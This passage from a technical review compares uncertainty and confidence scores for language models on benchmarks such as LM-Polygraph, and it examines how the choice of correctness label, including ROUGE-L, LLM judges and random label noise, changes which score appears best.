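| French to English, AlignScore | 0.09, 0.08 | 0.12, 0.10 | 0.21, 0.22 |
| German to English, COMET | 0.50, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.40 | 0.41, 0.34 |
| German to English, AlignScore | 0.11, 0.12 | 0.13, 0.15 | 0.31, 0.29 |

MSP does best on MMLU, where it ranks first of all 28 scores for Stable LM and second for Mistral. Each answer is a single letter, so the probability isn't split among different wordings. Sampling can only approximate the probabilities that MSP uses directly, and answers like "A" and "B" probably give the language-inference model little meaning to compare. On CoQA and TriviaQA, DegMat beats MSP by less than 0.1 and requires several extra generations per question.

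P(True) was close to useless on these models, with average PRRs of 0.03 and −0.03 over the four question sets. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that the models were too small, because the method had beaten MSP in earlier tests on models with at least 70 billion parameters. Most density-based scores also did poorly, probably because a wrong answer to a familiar kind of question isn't necessarily unusual.

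### Longer answers

Vashurin and colleagues also grouped the outputs of all seven tasks by length and computed PRR within each group, using AlignScore as the quality measure.

| Length in characters | MSP | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | DegMat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
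| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

MSP falls from 0.71 to 0.26, while DegMat ends almost where it began. Longer answers involve more choices of wording, which together lower MSP. Dividing by length does not solve this, since perplexity, which does so, falls just as far. DegMat compares meanings, so most differences in wording do not affect it.

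The table probably overstates DegMat's advantage, though. DegMat's PRR reaches 0.77 and 0.78 on outputs of 86 to 210 characters, but it never exceeds 0.41 on any one of the four datasets with longer answers, whichever quality measure is used. This is probably because each length group mixes tasks. The average AlignScore is below 0.1 for summaries and above 0.8 for translations, so a confidence score can do well just by being lower for summaries than for translations, which doesn't help anyone decide which translations to withhold.

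Within single tasks, the effect of length is less clear. MSP beats DegMat on GSM8k, which has the longest answers, and on both translation sets when COMET is the quality measure. DegMat beats MSP on translation only when AlignScore is the measure, possibly because DegMat and AlignScore both use models that judge whether one text supports another. Vashurin and colleagues recommend sample-based methods for longer outputs, but their results support this advice only for some tasks and quality measures.

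In summarization, a score's performance can depend heavily on the quality measure. One score based on mutual information, which compares a text's probability with and without the source article, had a PRR of 0.61 on Stable LM's summaries with ROUGE-L grades and 0.04 with AlignScore. SAR, which weights tokens and sampled answers by their relevance to the meaning, was the best overall. On the question sets, its PRR averaged 0.41 and 0.48 for the two models, close to MSP. On summaries and translations, it averaged 0.26 for both models, while MSP averaged 0.12 and 0.18.

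### Asking models for a number

Vashurin and colleagues tried six ways of asking a model for its confidence. The model could give a number with its answer or in a second step, offer one guess or several, reason first, or choose a phrase such as "likely", which the researchers converted to a number. The table again uses PRR to compare the best of these variants with the best sampling method.

| Model | Method | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU |
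|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Stated confidence | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Sampling | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Stated confidence | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Sampling | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Stable LM 2 12B Chat | Stated confidence | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Stable LM 2 12B Chat | Sampling | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.23 |

Stated confidence wins on multiple choice for two of the three models and ties for the third, but it loses on every other task. This is partly because sampling works badly on multiple choice. Questions on which a model picks the same letter every time all tie at the lowest uncertainty, while a stated number can still separate them. Multiple-choice questions also list the rival answers, which may help a model judge how close the choice was. Open questions have no such list, and small models in particular tend to state high confidence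 whatever they answer.

The comparison is imperfect because asking a model for its confidence can change its answers as well as its confidence scores. On MMLU, the variant that asks for reasoning first raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 0.76 to 0.79 but lowered Stable LM's from 0.51 to 0.43. The table also shows the best variant for each dataset, chosen using the results, which someone choosing a method in advance would not have.

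### From raw scores to confidences between 0 and 1

Most readers would find it hard to interpret a raw score such as a DegMat value of 0.48, so the benchmark's third part converts each raw score into a confidence between 0 and 1 that should match the expected quality of the answer. Vashurin and colleagues fit the conversion on outputs whose quality they know, then measure the average squared difference between confidence and quality on new outputs.

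Binning sorts the examples used for fitting into groups by uncertainty, then gives each new answer the average quality of its group as its confidence. Answers in the same group therefore get the same confidence, and a more uncertain group can get a higher confidence than a less uncertain one. For example, if three equally large groups, from least to most uncertain, have average qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7, an answer in the most uncertain group gets a confidence of 0.7, while one in the middle group gets 0.6.

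Isotonic regression instead fits the curve that comes closest to the data without rising as uncertainty increases. In this example it merges the middle and most uncertain groups and gives both a quality of 0.65. Ordinary isotonic regression would leave the curve flat there, giving those answers the same confidence. Vashurin and colleagues use a centred version that joins the midpoints of flat stretches with sloping lines, so that a more uncertain answer still gets a lower confidence.

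The results match this reasoning. Isotonic regression changed PRR by no more than 0.001 for all but one score, whose PRR fell by 0.031. Binning lowered PRR by 0.375 for a score that counts the distinct meanings among the samples, but raised it by 0.784 for P(True). The raw P(True) score had ranked many answers backwards, and binning replaced that order with one learned from the labels. The gain therefore comes from the fitting data and is little evidence that P(True) itself works well.

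For almost every score, both conversions had lower squared errors than two simpler ones that rescale the scores without using quality. The squared error is closer to the Brier score, with grades in place of right and wrong, than to ECE, which Vashurin and colleagues compare it to. It therefore rewards ranking as well as calibration. A converted confidence of 0.7 means an expected AlignScore of 0.7, not a 70% chance of being right. Because they fitted each curve on all the tasks together, it may suit none of them. For example, a good translation and a poor summary could have the same raw score and so get the same confidence.

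### Rank calibration

The models in these tests are small and, by 2026, old. Most of the results also treat AlignScore's ratings as the truth, although AlignScore is a model that can misjudge an answer. Agnimo and colleagues mainly address this problem with the labels. They test three open models that are no newer, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2, but they define errors separately for each of four tasks. For RAGTruth, human annotators marked statements that a supplied document does not support. For the other three tasks, a larger Llama model judged short answers to questions based on Wikipedia, the factual support in long answers, and whether a model rejected questions about things that do not exist.

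The LM-Polygraph benchmark uses AUROC, PRR and rank calibration. A score is rank-calibrated if expected quality falls steadily as uncertainty rises. This is less strict than ordinary calibration because the scores need not match any probability. It also works with graded quality, without a cutoff between right and wrong answers. The P(True) scores on function calls described earlier would fail this test, because accuracy did not rise steadily with them.

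To compute the rank-calibration error, Agnimo's group sorted the answers by uncertainty into ten equal-sized bins and compared each bin's rank by uncertainty with its rank by average quality. The error is 0 if average quality falls with every step up in uncertainty, and 0.5 if it rises with every step. Each cell below gives AUROC, PRR and rank-calibration error, averaged over the three models. The last column uses the number of tokens in the answer as the uncertainty score.

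| Task | MSP | Claim-conditioned probability | DegMat | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to a document | 0.64, 0.33, 0.16 | 0.61, 0.26, 0.19 | 0.43, −0.11, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.40, 0.10 |
| Short answers | 0.71, 0.36, 0.13 | 0.72, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.75, 0.43, 0.11 | 0.61, 0.15, 0.16 |
| Long answers | 0.56, 0.06, 0.19 | 0.62, 0.19, 0.10 | 0.57, 0.15, 0.14 | 0.49, −0.05, 0.36 |
| Rejecting invented things | 0.67, 0.31, 0.18 | 0.73, 0.41, 0.15 | 0.47, −0.05, 0.36 | 0.70, 0.41, 0.25 |

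On a given task, mostly the same scores do well on all three metrics. One exception is the questions about invented things, where answer length beats MSP on AUROC and PRR but has a worse rank-calibration error. Long answers to these questions were wrong more often, but quality did not fall steadily with length.

Rank-calibration error can also be high for a score that separates right answers from wrong ones well. Agnimo and colleagues included AlignScore, which had access to the reference answers, as a comparison. On the short questions, its better version had an AUROC of 0.90 and a PRR of 0.82, far above any uncertainty score, yet its rank-calibration error was 0.22, worse than MSP's 0.13. About nine in ten of these answers were wrong, so a very good score puts nearly all the right ones in the first group or two, leaving eight groups that barely differ in quality. The low base rate of right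 answers probably explains much of the error, and a comparison by this metric alone would have favoured the weaker scores.

The ranking of scores carries over very little between tasks. Agnimo's group measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For the same model on different tasks, the average tau was only 0.09 to 0.13. For different models on the same task, it was 0.71 on long answers and 0.66 on short ones, but 0.34 on faithfulness and 0.30 on invented things. A benchmark average like LM-Polygraph's therefore poorly predicts which scores will work best on a new task, even for a model it covers.

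The faithfulness task shows why it is worth including a simple baseline such as answer length. For the larger Llama 2 model, length was the best predictor of an unsupported statement, with an AUROC of 0.75. Such statements appeared in 27% of the shortest fifth of its answers and 85% of the longest fifth. When Agnimo and colleagues compared answers of similar length, length predicted little. Within each length group, MSP still had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.75 for Mistral, but it was near chance or worse for both Llama models.

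### Questions with several answers, or none

Most question sets so far assume that each question has one right answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests what happens when this isn't true. It contains 539 sets of three related questions. The first version has a single right answer, so a wrong answer reflects missing knowledge. The second has several right answers and asks for any one of them, for example one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The third omits a detail needed to answer it. In an example from the rewriting instructions, a question about the first club to win three named football tournaments becomes one about "all three of those tournaments", without naming them. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and human annotators accepted, edited or rejected each one.

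The study tested 16 scores on four open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters and on GPT-4.1. GPT-5 graded the answers and agreed with a human annotator on at least 98% of a sample of each type. A response to an ambiguous question counted as correct only if the model asked for clarification or declined to answer. The models did so for at most 3.5% of these questions, so nearly all their responses to them counted as errors. The table gives the average PRR over the five models, for rejection rates up to 75%.

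| Score | Single answer | Several answers | Single plus ambiguous | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| DegMat | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Semantic density, the best score on single-answer questions, measures how much probability lies on sampled answers close in meaning to the main one. All 16 scores did worse on average when anything besides missing knowledge caused uncertainty, though for different reasons. If a question has N equally good answers and the model divides its probability evenly among them, each gets 1/N. The negative log-probability of a right answer is then log N, about 2.1 for eight answers, which makes the right answer look like an error. Sampling methods have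 the same problem, because the samples can disagree even when all are right.

When a question is ambiguous, the model usually settles on one reading and answers it consistently, so these answers look more certain than ordinary wrong ones. A threshold that catches answers where the model lacks knowledge therefore lets many of them through. A single score also doesn't show how the system should respond, because it could search for a missing fact but should ask the user what an ambiguous question means.

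The averages hide large differences between models. When questions had several valid answers instead of one, MSP's PRR fell from 0.707 to 0.206 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 but rose slightly, from 0.539 to 0.550, for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. *Why Don't You Know?* suggests that a smaller model may know only one of the valid answers and keep repeating it. The PRR of GPT-4.1's stated confidence fell from 0.855 on single-answer questions to about 0.3 in each of the other settings. The 0.855 is based on only 28 errors in 539 answers, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

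A smaller test covered two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, with five methods that need only text. All five again did best on single-answer questions. When all three question types were mixed, DegMat's PRR fell from 0.690 to 0.317 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.623 to 0.182 for GPT-5.6. Stated confidence fell much less, from 0.625 to 0.542 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.478 to 0.422 for GPT-5.6, and was the best of the five methods on the mixture for both models. Several sampling methods beat it on single-answer questions, so a test limited to those questions would have ranked a different method first.

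## How correctness labels can change the winner

On the LM-Polygraph translation tasks, MSP beat DegMat when COMET graded the translations and lost when AlignScore did, although the translations and confidence scores were the same. Errors in right-or-wrong labels can also change the winner. An incorrect label penalizes every confidence score that ranked the answer correctly, but it can penalize some much more than others.

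Most researchers rely on automatic correctness labels. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that 61 used an automated grader. Only 14 of those checked the grader against human judgements. LLM judges were the most common choice, used in 26 papers, while 19 papers used word overlap and 14 used exact or near-exact matching.

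### Length in the score and in the label

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) kept the answers and confidence scores fixed and changed only the correctness labels. Four open models of about 7 billion parameters answered questions from four datasets, each in one short but complete sentence. The researchers applied eight scoring methods to the answers, including MSP, perplexity, semantic entropy and probes. They then labelled the answers with seven correctness functions: several word-overlap measures, others that compare numerical representations of the answer and the reference answer, AlignScore, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model prompted to act as a judge. To find out which labels to trust, they also had four people label each of 450 answers from one of the models.

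ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. Precision is the share of the answer's words in that series, and recall is the share of the reference's words. The usual version combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" gets an F1 of 1. The answer "The capital of France is Paris" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/6, so its F1 is 0.29. With a threshold of 0.3, which some studies use, this correct answer counts as an error. So does any other answer of six or more words when the reference is one word.

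MSP also tends to be lower for long answers. If the correctness label is biased against long answers too, the score and the label will agree even when length is unrelated to correctness. Suppose a model gives four right answers and four wrong ones, with two short and two long answers in each group. A score that gives short answers high confidence and long ones low confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 here, no better than chance. Now suppose the label wrongly marks the two long right answers as errors. Two answers are still labelled right, both short, and six are labelled wrong, four of them long. There are 12 ways to pair an answer labelled right with one labelled wrong, and the score orders eight of these pairs correctly and ties on four. Each tie counts as half, so the measured AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83.

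Santilli and colleagues included answer length alone as a baseline. It was competitive with established methods under word-overlap labels and labels from numerical text comparison, but ranked last under AlignScore and the prompted judge. The rankings of MSP, perplexity and the probes also changed a great deal with the label. They suggest that length may explain why MSP ranked so high in an early LM-Polygraph study.

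The language-model graders, AlignScore and the prompted judge, agreed best with the human labels, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that uses recall alone and requires the whole reference to appear in the answer. The scoring methods also ranked in fairly similar orders under these three labels. Recall does not penalize extra words, but it also gives full marks to an answer that lists five cities including Paris when the reference is just "Paris".

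For the other labels, agreement with people depended heavily on the threshold. The best threshold varied with the dataset and with how wordy the answers were, and a badly chosen threshold could give almost every answer the same label. Published studies have used ROUGE-L thresholds from 0.1 to 1, so two papers that report "ROUGE-L correctness" may have labelled the same answer differently.

### When length is a real signal

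*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) made a similar comparison with two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on three question sets. It labelled each answer twice, once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The table gives AUROC for Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google. EigenScore and eRank measure how much the model's hidden states vary.

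| Score | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |

Semantic entropy goes from fourth place to first. The top two scores under ROUGE-L, eRank and EigenScore, are also the most closely correlated with length, at 0.80 and 0.89 on Mistral's answers. The paper's abstract describes performance drops of up to 45.9%. That is the drop for perplexity in this table, calculated as a percentage of the lower figure. As a percentage of the ROUGE-L figure, the drop is 31%.

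Judge labels sometimes raise AUROC instead of lowering it. For Llama on TriviaQA, they raised semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.769 to 0.832. The gap between the two sets of results also narrowed when the prompt included five example answers, probably because the models' answers then looked more like the references. Llama's average AUROC for EigenScore fell from 0.763 to 0.686 without examples, but only from 0.761 to 0.747 with them.

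To isolate the effect of length, Janiak and colleagues repeated sentences in Mistral's answers without adding information. With ROUGE-L labels, AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions.

Length was still a useful score under judge labels. For Mistral, the length of a single answer had an average AUROC of 0.693 over the three question sets, better than perplexity at 0.635 and not far below semantic entropy at 0.732. For Llama, length did worse, at 0.671 compared with 0.784 for perplexity. Santilli and colleagues found that length ranked last under judge labels. The prompts may explain the difference. Santilli's group asked for a complete sentence, which probably made the lengths more uniform. Janiak's group asked for concise answers, and a long answer despite that instruction may be a sign that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Length also predicted unsupported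 statements in the document task of Agnimo and colleagues, where people supplied the labels.

A confidence score can depend on answer length without being flawed. But if the correctness label also depends on length for reasons unrelated to correctness, a test cannot show whether the score tracks correctness or only shares the label's length bias.

Janiak and colleagues also had three people label 200 of Mistral's answers. Agreement with these people was 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE-L, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But the researchers picked the sample to include many answers on which the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed, so these figures do not show how accurate either method is on ordinary answers.

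### Random label errors

Not every labelling mistake favours one score over another. Suppose a fraction a of the answers labelled right are really wrong, and a fraction b of those labelled wrong are really right. Suppose also that the mislabelled answers are a random selection, so that a mislabelled right answer has the same spread of confidence as any other right answer, and likewise for wrong ones. Measured AUROC compares pairs of one answer labelled right and one labelled wrong, and each pair falls into one of four cases:

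| Labelled right, really | Labelled wrong, really | Chance of this case | Chance that the first has higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | (1 − a)(1 − b) | AUROC |
| right | right | (1 − a)b | 1/2 |
| wrong | wrong | a(1 − b) | 1/2 |
| wrong | right | ab | 1 − AUROC |

In the second and third cases, both answers belong to the same true group, so either is equally likely to have the higher confidence. In the fourth, both labels are wrong and the comparison is backwards. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives:

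measured AUROC = (1 − a − b) × AUROC + (a + b)/2

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved this result for classifiers in general in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. If both fractions equal p, the measured AUROC is (1 − 2p) × the true AUROC + p, the formula that Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) give in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*. With p = 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.1 = 0.74. A perfect AUROC of 1 is measured as 0.90, and one at chance level stays at 0.5.

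Random errors therefore pull every score toward 0.5 by the same proportion. A rival with a true AUROC of 0.75 would appear as 0.70, so the gap shrinks from 0.05 to 0.04 but the order stays the same. On average, the order is preserved as long as a + b is less than 1, but in a small test set a few chance labeling errors can still swap two close scores.

The fractions a and b describe the labelled groups, so they can differ greatly from the grader's error rate. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and the grader mislabels a random tenth of the right answers and a random tenth of the wrong ones. It labels 810 right answers and 10 wrong ones as right, so a is only 0.012. But it labels 90 wrong answers and 90 right ones as wrong, so b is 0.5. A true AUROC of 0.80 then appears as 0.65, and the gap between two confidence scores' AUROCs shrinks by about half. Ielanskyi and colleagues'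 simpler formula assumes equal numbers of right and wrong answers and would give 0.74. A grader that is accurate enough for a weak model may therefore be too inaccurate for a strong one, because the strong model makes fewer errors and mislabelled right answers make up more of the group labelled wrong.

### Errors that follow the score

The derivation fails if the mislabelled answers have unusually high or low confidence. In the eight-answer example, two of the four correct answers were labelled incorrect, and both were long. A score based on length gives those two the lowest confidence of the four correct answers.

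A rival to that score ignores length. It gives high confidence to all four right answers and one wrong answer, and low confidence to the other three wrong answers. Here a is 0 and b is 2/6, so the formula gives the result we would expect for each score if the label errors were random.

| Score | True AUROC | Predicted for random errors | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on length | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
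| Rival | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The rival gets exactly the predicted value because it gives all right answers the same confidence, including the mislabelled ones. The length score is useless, but it gets much more than its predicted value and beats the rival, which is a good score. Collecting more answers of the same kind would not change this ranking, because the measured values would settle at 0.83 for the length score and 0.75 for the rival.

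Santilli and colleagues derive how labeling errors distort a confidence score's measured performance. A score looks better than it is if wrong answers labeled correct tend to have high confidence, or if correct answers labeled wrong tend to have low confidence. It looks worse if the pattern is reversed. Answer length is one possible cause of such patterns. Rare words could be another, because they could lower both an answer's token probabilities and its overlap with the reference, which would make MSP look better than it is.

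### Choosing a convenient label

If different correctness labels favour different confidence scores, a researcher can make a method look better by choosing the label. To test how far this can go, Ielanskyi and colleagues searched for the correctness function and settings that most improved the rank of each of 14 scores. They then counted how often each score reached the top three across their combinations of models and question sets. As a reference, they used the average over many LLM judges.

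| Score | Top three, judge average | Top three, most favourable label |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum token probability | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| MSP | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Answer length | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalized | 56.2% | 66.7% |

The minimum token probability is the probability of the least likely token in the answer. A random ranking would put each score in the top three about 21% of the time. The minimum token probability ranks in the top three less often than that when correctness is judged by the reference standard, but half the time when it is judged by a convenient label.

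These figures are upper limits, and they do not show that any published study chose its label this way. Part of the increase would appear even if labels differed only by random noise, because the best of many noisy results is usually better than the average. A researcher who tried several labels and reported the one with the clearest result would produce a similar effect, even without intending to cheat.

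Some label differences come from obscure software details. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of words, and BLEU counts shared runs of up to four words. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that widely used versions of ROUGE-2 return zero if either text has fewer than two words, and widely used versions of BLEU return zero if either has fewer than four. Most reference answers in their question sets have only one or two words, so BLEU can give zero to an answer that matches the reference exactly.

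They propose three remedies. One is to average over judges. They label the answers several times with different judge models, prompts and random samples, compute AUROC separately for each set of labels, and take the mean. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a score's AUROC reached 0.04, as large as many differences between methods. With four judges it was about half that, and using more than ten reduced it little further. Labelling for all their experiments cost about $40.

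The halving is less informative than it looks, because Ielanskyi and colleagues estimated the spread by drawing judge results at random from those they had collected, and the mean of four independent draws always has half the standard deviation of one. The calculation shows how much the choice of judge matters, but not whether the average is right, since averaging over more judges does not remove an error they all share.

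Another remedy is to use tasks that a program can check exactly, which avoids any bias from a judge. Ielanskyi and colleagues used coding problems with automated tests, and COLLIE, a dataset of writing tasks with rules that a program can verify. They also used these tasks to test the judges, which did poorly on COLLIE. Under the standard prompt, a judge decides whether an answer means the same as the reference, but a text can follow all the rules and have nothing in common with the reference. Only the largest judges with a reworded prompt produced a ranking of the confidence scores that was related to the ranking from exact checks.

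However, Ielanskyi and colleagues and Agnimo's group both found that different methods did best on different tasks, so results on exact tasks can't show which score is best for factual questions.

The third remedy is to combine the results with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Each combination of model and dataset counts as a game between two scores, and the one with the higher AUROC wins. All scores start at 1,000 points, and the winner of each game takes points from the loser, more if the win was unexpected. After many games, the difference d between two ratings gives the expected chance of winning:

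chance that the higher-rated score wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In Elo ratings, a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning a comparison, and a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one. The ratings can compare confidence scores tested on only partly overlapping sets of tasks, and they make it harder to pick out one flattering result from a large table. But they count a win by 0.001 the same as a win by 0.2, and they depend on which tasks the researchers include. They also inherit any bias in the correctness labels, such as one that favours long answers in every comparison.

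### Language models as judges

Santilli et al., Janiak et al. and Ielanskyi et al. all prefer LLM judges to word overlap for ordinary questions. *Position* (2026) objects that an unreliable judge makes any evaluation of a confidence score suspect. The derivation suggests a narrower concern, that the judge's errors may correlate with the scores. A judge that makes a moderate number of random errors still ranks scores correctly on average.

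Variation between a judge's runs is a less serious problem than errors it repeats in every run. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, a 2026 paper on combining several models' answers, two judges from different companies gave the same right-or-wrong label to 98 of 100 answers. In a manual check of another 100 answers, people disagreed with the judge on fewer than 6%. If the errors were random and both a and b were 0.06, a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear as 0.76. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that random sampling had only a minor effect on a judge's labels, while the prompt had a much larger effect on some tasks. Averaging over runs reduces the variation from sampling but doesn't correct the repeated errors caused by a poorly worded prompt.

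Errors are more dangerous when the judge shares them with the model being tested. Suppose a model answers with a misconception and reports high confidence. If the same model then judges the answer, it may mark it correct, and the test will count the high confidence as justified. Santilli and colleagues warn about this but expect the effect to be limited because judges make few errors.

Even a few labeling errors can be enough to change which score wins. Suppose a confidence score has an AUROC of 0.80 on 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, and the judge marks four of the wrong answers as right. The measured AUROC is 0.78 if those four are chosen at random, but 0.90 if they have the highest confidence of all 100 answers. The second case is extreme, but it shows how a judge that agrees with people on 96% of answers could make one score look much better than it is.

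The usual safeguard is to give the judge the reference answer, so that it does not have to recall the fact. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) has the judge decide only whether the model's answer matches the reference. The study also uses different judges to label the data for training its scores and for testing them. Comparing an answer with a reference is much easier than recalling a fact, but the judge and the score could still share a weakness. Santilli and colleagues suggest that wording and writing style could influence both a judge and a model's stated confidence.

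Ilia and Aziz provide some direct evidence. They used Llama 3.1 8B to judge answers from several models, including itself. On TriviaQA, the wrong answers it accepted from itself tended to have high length-normalized probability, so marking them correct makes that score look better. Shared errors would produce this pattern, but the sample had only 100 answers, and the study included no comparison that could show whether using the same model to answer and judge was the cause.

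Ilia and Aziz's main experiment compares many automated labels with human ones. Four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters answered 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA, half of them ambiguous. People labelled every answer, and Ilia and Aziz used those labels to rank seven confidence scores by AUROC. They then repeated the ranking with automated labels, ranging from exact matching to GPT-5.4-mini. They called an automated label good if its F1 was above 0.7, bad if it was below 0.3, and medium in between. F1 here measures how well a label identifies the answers that people call right.

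For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on TriviaQA, the table shows the AUROC of the scores that were best and worst under human labels. Semantic confidence is the share of sampled answers that do not contradict the main one. Entropy measures the spread of the sampled answers without grouping them by meaning.

| Labels | Semantic confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Good | 0.74 | 0.62 |
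| Medium | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Bad | 0.71 | 0.96 |

Good labels preserve the order, but medium and bad ones reverse it. Random errors could not cause this reversal, because they would move entropy toward 0.5, not up to 0.96. Over all 12 combinations of model and question type, the true winner's average rank was between 1.0 and 2.3 under good labels, but as low as 6.4 out of seven under bad ones.

Ilia and Aziz conclude that label errors harm the best scores most. Random errors would produce part of this effect, because they pull scores toward 0.5 and so lower the highest ones most. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, good labels lowered the best score from 0.92 to 0.81 and the worst from 0.69 to 0.62. Random errors with a + b = 0.2 would lower them to 0.84 and 0.65. Luck probably also plays a part, because the score that ranks first on 100 human-labelled answers is likely to have benefited from chance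 and to do less well under any other labels.

A high F1 does not guarantee a reliable ranking either. Among labels with an F1 of 0.8 to 0.9, some reproduced the human ranking of the scores much better than others. F1 reflects how many answers a label gets wrong, but not whether those answers had high or low confidence. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend having people label a sample of answers and comparing how the scores rank under the human and automated labels. In their experiments, 100 answers were enough to tell good labels from bad ones, but that is too few to separate two similar scores, since an AUROC of 0.80 on 100 answers has a standard error of about 0.04 even if half the answers are wrong. The same check applies to judges of individual claims.

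Disagreement among judges can help people decide which answers to check first. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most and found obvious problems with most of them. One had the reference answer "(Wild) at", apparently a damaged version of "wild cat". Another asked who had become prime minister of Canada "in November last year" without giving the year. No judge can reliably label answers to such questions, and Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest removing them from the test.

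## Checking individual claims in generated biographies

Testing confidence scores on individual claims can require dozens of correctness labels for a single biography, rather than the one label needed for a whole answer. The task grew out of *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which grades models by the share of their factual statements that a trusted source supports. Min's group asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people, split the texts into single-fact statements, and paid people to check each one against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of InstructGPT's statements, 58.3% of ChatGPT's and 71.5% of those from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so one label per sentence would have been too coarse.

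FActScore grades models, but its method of splitting text into facts and checking each one against a source also provides labels for testing confidence scores. The method assumes that the source clearly settles each fact, that all facts matter equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps these assumptions. The assumptions hold fairly well for biographies, where two annotators agreed on about 90% of labels. Most disagreements concerned facts open to interpretation, such as whether Gerhard Fischer, who commercialized the metal detector, counts as an inventor.

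### From a biography to labelled claims

Vashurin and colleagues automated the test for the claim-level part of the LM-Polygraph benchmark. They had GPT-4 list the most famous people since 1900, then had each model under test generate 100 biographies of up to 256 tokens. If a biography contained the earlier example sentence about Marie Curie, GPT-4 would split that sentence into five atomic claims: her place of birth, her year of birth, the prize, her place of death, and her year of death.

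GPT-4 then picks out the words in the original sentence that express each claim. For "Marie Curie was born in 1867", these are "Marie Curie", "born" and "1867". This is necessary because GPT-4 wrote the claim, and the model under test gave probabilities only for the words in the biography.

Finally, GPT-4 reasons about each claim and labels it supported, unsupported or unknown. It should label Curie's place of death unsupported and the other four claims supported. GPT-4 only builds the test, and the uncertainty scores come from the model that wrote the biography.

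### Claim-conditioned probability

MSP reflects uncertainty about wording and about which fact to mention next, as well as uncertainty about whether the fact is true. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) introduces claim-conditioned probability, which is designed to exclude the first two kinds of uncertainty.

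The method goes through the claim word by word and takes the ten most likely alternatives at each position. A word may consist of several tokens, so it first completes each alternative to a whole word. A language-inference model then compares the claim up to that point with a version that ends in the alternative word. The new version may imply the original, contradict it or do neither. Suppose the model has written "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in" and gives these probabilities for the next word:

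| Next word | Probability | Compared with "born in 1867" |
|---|---|---|
| 1867 | 0.50 | same meaning |
| November | 0.30 | neither implies nor contradicts it |
| 1868 | 0.12 | contradicts it |
| 1866 | 0.08 | contradicts it |

The method leaves out "November", which would have begun a statement about the month, and computes what share of the remaining probability preserves the meaning:

probability for the word = same meaning / (same meaning + contradicting) = 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.20) = 0.71

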